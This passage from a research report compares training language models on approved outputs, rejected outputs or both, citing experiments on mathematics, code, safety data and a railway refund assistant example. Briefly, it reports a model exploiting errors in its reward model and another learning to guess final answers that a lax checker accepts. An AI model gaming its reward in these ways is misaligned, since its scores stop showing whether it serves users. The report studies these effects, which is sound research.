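| Both, approvals at one-tenth weight | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 |

With one attempt, approved-only training achieved about four-fifths of PPO's improvement on MATH and the best result on AIME, but with 256 attempts it did worse than no training on both tests. It concentrated the model's probability on a few ways of solving each problem, so the model was less likely to find another when those failed. Rejected-only training kept the answers varied. The AIME figures are rough because the competition has only 30 problems, so the gap between 50.0 and 53.3 is one problem.

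A railway assistant sends each customer one answer, so only the single-attempt columns are relevant to it. A high score over 256 attempts is useful only if something can pick out the correct answer afterwards, as a complete set of tests can for computer code.

Approved-only training did much worse on a second model, Qwen3-4B. This model can reason at length before answering, and in that mode it solves 94.5% of the MATH problems at the first attempt. Zhu and colleagues trained it with that mode switched off, to see which method would recover the ability to reason this well. Rejected-only training reached 94.0% and GRPO 93.9%. Approved-only training did not improve the model, and made it clearly worse on MATH. Apparently it reinforced the model's usual short answers, which were often correct, at the expense of longer reasoning that would have solved more problems.

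Results from training only on rejected outputs declined noticeably after several hundred steps. Adding approved outputs at a tenth of the weight of rejected ones avoided the decline.

### A less favourable test

Tang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, repeated the comparison on three models, using the reinforcement-learning method DAPO to train on both kinds of answer. On Qwen2.5-7B-Math, training on either kind alone raised the training reward, but less than training on both. With 32 attempts, rejected-only training matched DAPO but did not beat it.

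The other two models did worse. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which had already learned from a stronger model's reasoning, lost ability when trained on only approved or only rejected outputs, and improved steadily only when trained on both. Qwen3-8B-Base had no such preparation, and approved-only training taught it to guess the answer without working through the problem. Its reward fell sharply, then recovered because some guesses were right and the checker evaluated only the final answer. With rejected-only training, the same model made no steady progress and eventually produced garbled text. Each penalty moved probability away from the model's likely tokens, and over time some of it went to tokens unrelated to the problem.

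Tang and colleagues also varied the weights of approved and rejected answers on Qwen2.5-7B-Math. The ratio of the weights mattered more than their size, and giving approvals half the weight of rejections produced the best results on validation problems. Zhu and colleagues gave approvals one-tenth the weight of rejections, so there is little reason to treat either ratio as a general rule.

### How a penalty raises other answers

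Suppose a customer with a non-refundable ticket asks whether a refund is possible. The assistant's next word is "yes" with probability 0.5, "no" with probability 0.4 and "perhaps" with probability 0.1, and "yes" is wrong. If developers removed "yes" completely and left the ratio of the others unchanged, "no" would rise to 0.8 and "perhaps" to 0.2. Nobody has approved either word; "no" is more likely because of the model's earlier training.

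Training by small steps has a slightly different effect. A language model calculates a number z for each possible token, called a *logit*, and turns the logits into probabilities by

π(v) = e^(z_v) / (sum of e^z over all tokens).

Let w be the token that the developers penalise. Zhu and colleagues calculate how the logits change when training takes a small step to lower π(w). Up to the step size, the changes are

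- for the penalised token: −π(w)(1 − π(w))
- for any other token v: +π(w)π(v)

With the probabilities above, the logit of "yes" falls by 0.25, while that of "no" rises by 0.20 and that of "perhaps" by 0.05. The two rises are proportional to the probabilities those words already had. Because these are changes in logits, "no" gains a larger share of the probability than a proportional split would give it. The figures in the table were calculated for this report, treating each logit as a separate adjustable number.

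| | "Yes" | "No" | "Perhaps" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 40% | 10% |
| After one step of size 1 | 39.6% | 49.7% | 10.7% |
| After many small steps, with "yes" at 10% | 10% | 81.6% | 8.4% |
| If the other two had kept their ratio | 10% | 72% | 18% |

By the time "yes" has fallen to 10%, "perhaps" is less likely than at the start, although nobody penalised it. This helps if "no" is right. But if "perhaps" is right, for example because some such tickets do qualify, the penalties on "yes" have mostly made "no" more likely, and the staff must now reject that answer as well. An answer that had almost no probability at the start gains almost nothing from these penalties.

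The factor 1 − π(w) also protects words to which the model already gives a high probability. Penalising a wrong answer penalises the many good words in it too, but if the model gives the next word of a common phrase a probability of 0.99, that word's logit falls by only about 0.01 of the step size. The penalties for a mistake also stop once the model stops making it. Zhu and colleagues give both effects as reasons why rejected-only training preserves earlier knowledge, although the decline after several hundred steps suggests that they are not always enough.

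### Why the two one-sided methods differ

The probabilities of all possible answers add up to one, so lowering the total probability of the wrong answers raises that of the right answers by the same amount. Under the two objectives that Zhu and colleagues define, approved-only and rejected-only training would therefore make identical updates if developers could calculate this effect over every possible answer. The two methods' results must differ because of how the training estimates those updates, including which answers it happens to sample and how it limits each step.

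An example constructed for this report shows how sampling can reduce variety. Suppose the link to the refund form and the referral to the ticket office are both acceptable and equally likely. Eight drafts might contain five links and three referrals. Approved-only training then makes the link more likely in the next eight drafts, and so more likely to gain again. Over many rounds the assistant may stop mentioning the ticket office, even though the staff like both answers equally. Rejected-only training makes no update, because there is nothing to penalise.

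The advantage can shift on hard questions. If all eight drafts are wrong, the model learns nothing from the question under approved-only training, while rejected-only training penalizes all eight without any sample of a right answer. Those penalties may still help on average, but any particular set can move probability to answers that are no better.

*Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* proposes NOPO, a method for checkers whose rejections are more reliable than their approvals. NOPO penalises only rejected answers, and it weakens the penalty on any answer that has already become much less likely than it was under the starting model. It skips a question if all 16 of the model's answers fail. Otherwise it multiplies the penalties by the share of answers that passed, so approvals still affect training.

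On five tests of coding, logic and mathematics, NOPO raised the average share of problems that Qwen3-4B solved within 16 attempts from 46.9% to 52.9%, while GRPO raised it to 48.9%. For Qwen3-8B, NOPO raised the share from 44.9% to 52.1%, and GRPO raised it to 48.3%. GRPO did better only on the mathematics test with the larger model, where the checker caught fewer than one in ten wrong answers and so supplied few rejections.

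Whether GRPO or NOPO does better depends on the number of attempts allowed. On CodeContests, a set of programming problems, Qwen3-4B solved 25.0% at the first attempt without training, 26.9% after NOPO and 37.2% after GRPO. With eight attempts, it solved 45.8% after NOPO and 42.4% after GRPO. With 512 attempts, it solved 67.0% after NOPO and 48.5% after GRPO, which was less than the 51.1% it solved without training. The gains from NOPO also carried over better to other programming tests.

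NOPO still rewards false approvals to some extent. As argued above, penalising rejected answers moves probability to everything the checker passes, including wrong answers. In its first step, NOPO's loss pushes in the same direction as ordinary rejected-only training on each question. NOPO limits how far this push goes, but it can only penalise mistakes the checker catches.

### Subtracting the rejections from the drafts

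A reference model can make the source of the missing approvals explicit. Abdolmaleki, Piot and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from negative feedback, or positive feedback or both*, start from the probability that an answer succeeds, which is one minus the probability that it fails. This lets them describe the ideal model either as a collection of approved answers or as the reference model with the rejected answers taken out. For rejections alone, they maximise

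−E_rejected[log π(y)] − β · KL(π_ref ‖ π),

where the first term makes rejected answers less likely, and the second, with strength β, keeps the model π close to the reference model π_ref.

The railway's four answers show what this does, in a calculation worked out here. If the model can give any probability to each answer, then the best probability is proportional to

β · (share of drafts) − (share of rejections),

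as long as this is never negative.

| Answer | Share of drafts | Share of rejections | Result with β = 2.5 | Result with β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Links to the refund form | 40% | 10% | 60% | 47.5% |
| Refers to the ticket office | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Offers a voucher | 20% | 35% | 10% | 16.25% |
| Promises £40 | 10% | 25% | 0% | 6.25% |

With β = 2.5, the result is exactly the mixture of answers that the staff approve, although the training used no approvals. The drafts contain both approved and rejected answers, so subtracting the rejected ones leaves the approved ones. The right value of β is one divided by the share of drafts that the staff reject, here 1/0.4. Developers who have only drafts and a sample of rejections may not know that share, just as developers with drafts and approvals may not know the approval rate.

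If β is too low, the subtraction can give an answer a negative figure, and the objective then keeps improving as that answer's probability falls towards zero. This happens to the £40 promise at β = 2, and at β = 1 it also happens to the voucher, which the staff approve 30% of the time. In a neural network, pushing probabilities down without limit can also damage answers that share parameters with the penalised ones.

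Abdolmaleki and colleagues found this sensitivity in their experiments. On simulated control tasks, such as making a humanoid figure run, rejected-only training needed β above 1, while approved-only training worked with every value they tried, including zero. They also trained the language model Gemma 2B on 500,000 prompts. The model wrote four answers to each prompt, and a reward model ranked them. The top two counted as preferred and the bottom two as rejected, however good or bad all four were. Since half of the answers were rejected, the calculation above gives β = 2, the value they chose for rejected-only training.

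Training on approved outputs alone or rejected outputs alone improved Gemma's reward, and training on both improved it fastest. The model trained on both was also the first to exploit the reward model's errors. Its reward kept rising while it did worse in comparisons judged by GPT-4, another language model. A model that learns faster starts exploiting errors in its reward sooner, whether it learns from approvals or rejections.

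The largest difference came from a robot that stacks objects. The dataset held 140,000 recorded attempts, many of them bad, and a learned value function labelled the actions in the first 40,000 as good or bad. The average rewards were:

| Training data | Reward |
|---|---|
| Imitate all recorded attempts | 24 |
| Imitate approved actions only | 27 |
| Imitate all, with extra weight on approved actions | 26 |
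| Imitate all and penalise rejected actions | 77 |
| All three | 93 |

There were too few approved actions for the robot to learn from them alone. Imitating all the data gave it enough examples, but these included bad attempts. The rejections identified which parts not to imitate. Abdolmaleki and colleagues acknowledge that they built the dataset to make this effect strong. The rejections also account for only part of the score of 77, since the robot was imitating many successful attempts at the same time.

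### Rejections from people

The experiments on mathematics and code used automatic checkers, but in *Negating Negatives*, Duan, Yi and colleagues (2024) used human judgements of harmful answers. They found that in datasets of paired answers, the preferred answers were often only slightly less harmful than the rejected ones, and some were clearly toxic. They therefore discarded the preferred answers and developed *Distributional Dispreference Optimization*, which compares each human-rejected answer with several answers that the model generates.

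Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model to raise the probability of a preferred answer, relative to a reference model, by more than that of a rejected answer. Duan and colleagues change the DPO loss by replacing the preferred answer with an average over 11 of the model's own answers. Averaging reduces the influence of an occasional bad answer, and the model still has answers to favour as it moves away from the rejected one.

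They trained Alpaca-7B on one pair of answers for each of about 14,000 prompts from a safety dataset. Reward models scored the results for harmfulness, where lower is better, and for helpfulness, where higher is better. GPT-4 also compared each model with the original Alpaca.

| Training | Human-labelled answers used | Harmfulness | Helpfulness | Wins against Alpaca |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 1.36 | −11.86 | – |
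| Fine-tuning | Preferred | −0.35 | −12.18 | 35% |
| Penalties only | Rejected | 1.21 | −12.01 | 20% |
| DPO | Both | −1.02 | −13.39 | 32% |
| DPO with the model's own answers as winners | Rejected | −2.97 | −11.88 | 52% |
| Distributional Dispreference Optimization | Rejected | −4.27 | −13.17 | 62% |

The win rates don't count ties as wins, so a figure below 50% doesn't mean that a model usually lost. Penalties alone achieved almost nothing. The method that did best used no human approvals but relied on a substitute for them. The model wrote its 11 answers under extra instructions, including moral ones, that made the answers less harmful. Without those instructions, the harmfulness score was 1.09, close to Alpaca's original 1.36. Without the model's own answers, the score was −0.91. The people who wrote the instructions therefore supplied much of the information about what a good answer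 looks like.

*Kahneman–Tversky Optimization* (KTO), also from 2024, trains on single answers that people have labeled desirable or undesirable. It weights the labels using a theory that people feel losses more strongly than equal gains. *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (Cheng, 2026) reports that KTO matched DPO with far less data. The later experiments on mathematics and code also label each answer separately, which supports the more general point that training does not need pairs. Where answers can be checked automatically, recipes such as Olmo 3's now use reinforcement learning on such labels instead of KTO.

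### When a preferred answer becomes less likely

Training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers can lower the probability of the preferred answer. DPO's loss depends only on the difference between the changes in the two answers' log-probabilities, so it can decrease even when both answers become less likely, as long as the rejected answer's log-probability falls more.

If each answer had its own adjustable logit, training would always make the preferred answer more likely. This can fail in a language model because it uses the same parameters for many answers. Suppose the assistant promises £10 with probability 40%, promises £40 with probability 10%, and denies any refund with probability 50%. The staff prefer the £10 promise to the £40 one. In a simple model worked out here, training can change only one number, the effect of the amount promised on an answer's logit. To favour the £10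 promise over the £40 one, training lowers the logit by, say, 0.5 for every £10 promised.

| Answer | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Promises £10 (preferred) | 40% | 32% |
| Promises £40 (rejected) | 10% | 2% |
| Denies any refund (not compared) | 50% | 66% |

The assistant has learned the comparison correctly, since £10 is now much more likely relative to £40. But most of the probability has gone to an answer that nobody judged. If the customer is entitled to £10, the assistant has become worse. An approval of the £10 promise would help, because a loss that directly rewards the promise's probability increases when that probability falls. Abdolmaleki and colleagues include such a term in their objective for learning from both approved and rejected answers.

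### What a penalty can teach by accident

To penalise an answer, developers have to show it to the model. In 2023, Fabien Roger tested whether a model could later reproduce something it had seen only in penalised text. He used Pythia-160M, a small language model, and made-up passwords of 16 tokens, each chosen from 26 possibilities.

The model first learned the general form of the passwords from random examples. Roger then used DPO to teach it to avoid 2,560 particular passwords, showing it each one 60 times as the losing answer after the prefix "regular". In the last phase, he also trained it to produce 95% of those passwords after a different prefix, "reverse". He then measured how well it predicted the other 5%, which had appeared only as losing answers.

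At its best point in the last phase, the model gave the correct token a probability of about 4.3%, averaged over eight runs. This is about 13% higher than chance, which is 1 in 26, or 3.8%. Over all 16 tokens, that makes the model about seven times as likely as chance to guess the whole password, but the probability is still only about 1 in 6 × 10²¹. The model had therefore learned a little about the penalised passwords but could not reproduce them.

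The effect was statistically significant, but it appeared only in some Pythia models, and only when Roger held out fewer than a quarter of the penalised passwords, froze the first half of the network and used the two prefixes. It also needed a training phase that rewarded the model for reversing other penalties, which few developers would include. The result is still a reason to remove real passwords or personal details from rejected answers before training. Someone who can see a model's probabilities might also find penalised text more directly, by looking for tokens with unusually low probability.

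### Are prohibitions easier to learn than preferences?

Cheng's position paper explains the success of rejected-only training by a difference between preferences and prohibitions. Which of two answers is better depends on accuracy, tone, length, the user's knowledge and much else, and each of these affects how much the others matter. Cheng argues that no finite set of comparisons can capture all of this, so a model learns superficial signs of quality, such as agreement with the user. Prohibitions, in Cheng's account, are separate rules that someone can check one at a time. For example, an answer either reveals private information or it doesn't. There are finitely many such rules, and each one permanently removes some answers, so after enough of them, almost any remaining answer should be acceptable.

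Cheng compares this to Karl Popper's philosophy of science, in which one counterexample refutes a general claim but no number of confirming cases proves it. However, either an approval or a rejection can be the counterexample, depending on which general claim the learner started with. One rejection refutes the claim that all promises of a refund are acceptable, and one approval refutes the claim that none are.

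Swapping the labels in Gold's setting leads to the same objection, since it shows that rejections alone have no general advantage over approvals alone. Cheng's argument is strongest when only finitely many outputs are unacceptable, because rejections alone are then enough and approvals alone are not. But a finite list of rules can forbid infinitely many outputs. For example, "Never invent a citation" forbids an endless number of invented citations, so the learner has to generalise from the rejected examples to the rule.

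If the possible prohibitions do form a finite list, a learner can often find the right ones from approvals by dropping every prohibition that an approved answer breaks, as the closure rule does with checklists. Rejections alone are less informative about such a list than Cheng suggests. If the staff reject a draft that promises money and uses slang, the learner can't tell which was the problem, and no further rejection can prove that slang is allowed. The learner converges because the list of rules is limited, and it can use that limit with either kind of label.

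Whether the remaining answers are acceptable depends on the model's earlier training, as Cheng recognises. Most strings of words are neither harmful nor useful, so a model that chose tokens at random could avoid every prohibited answer and still write nonsense, unless nonsense were also prohibited. If exactly one output in a million is acceptable, such as a customer's correct booking reference, one approval identifies it, while rejections alone could require 999,999. In practice, Qwen3-8B-Base produced garbled text when the penalties continued and its prior did not keep its answers sensible. Cheng cites the results of Zhu and colleagues and of Duan and colleagues as support, but the first depended on models with strong mathematical training, and the second on the model's own answers and the instructions behind them.

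Prohibitions also depend on context more than Cheng allows. The assistant may read a customer's booking details only to that customer, and may promise £40 after only some cancellations. Such cases can in principle be labelled, since an output here includes the question as well as the answer. But ten yes-or-no facts about a booking give 1,024 combinations, and the staff may need to learn the effect of many of them. Cheng uses this same coupling between conditions to argue that preferences are inexhaustible.

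Prohibitions can also conflict. Suppose the assistant must never promise a refund that isn't due, never deny one that is, and never send away a customer whose question it could answer. If it can't find out whether a refund is due, any definite answer risks breaking one of the first two rules, and a referral may break the third. As Cheng says, each new rule narrows the set of permitted answers, but the rules together can leave no answer at all, or only polite refusals that break few safety rules but don't help anyone.

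Some of Cheng's other evidence has more than one explanation. Cheng attributes lower sycophancy in Claude, Anthropic's assistant, to training on a written list of principles that are mostly prohibitions, but models from different companies differ in many other ways. Customers who dislike being corrected can also reject true answers, so asking them for rejections would not remove the bias. Cheng predicts that more capable models will write shorter, denser answers because they have learned what to leave out, and supports this with informal observations. A model could learn the same habit from approvals of short answers, so even a careful measurement of length would not tell us which explanation is right.

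Cheng would use prohibitions for safety, factual accuracy and logical consistency, but would leave helpfulness, creativity and an appropriate tone to training on preferences, because these may be hard to specify by what to avoid. One of Duan and colleagues' experiments fits this division. They added high-quality positive answers, which GPT-4o helped select, to the training of Phi-3-mini, a smaller model than Alpaca. Harmfulness hardly changed, from −15.13 to −15.35, while helpfulness rose from −2.16 to 0.78.
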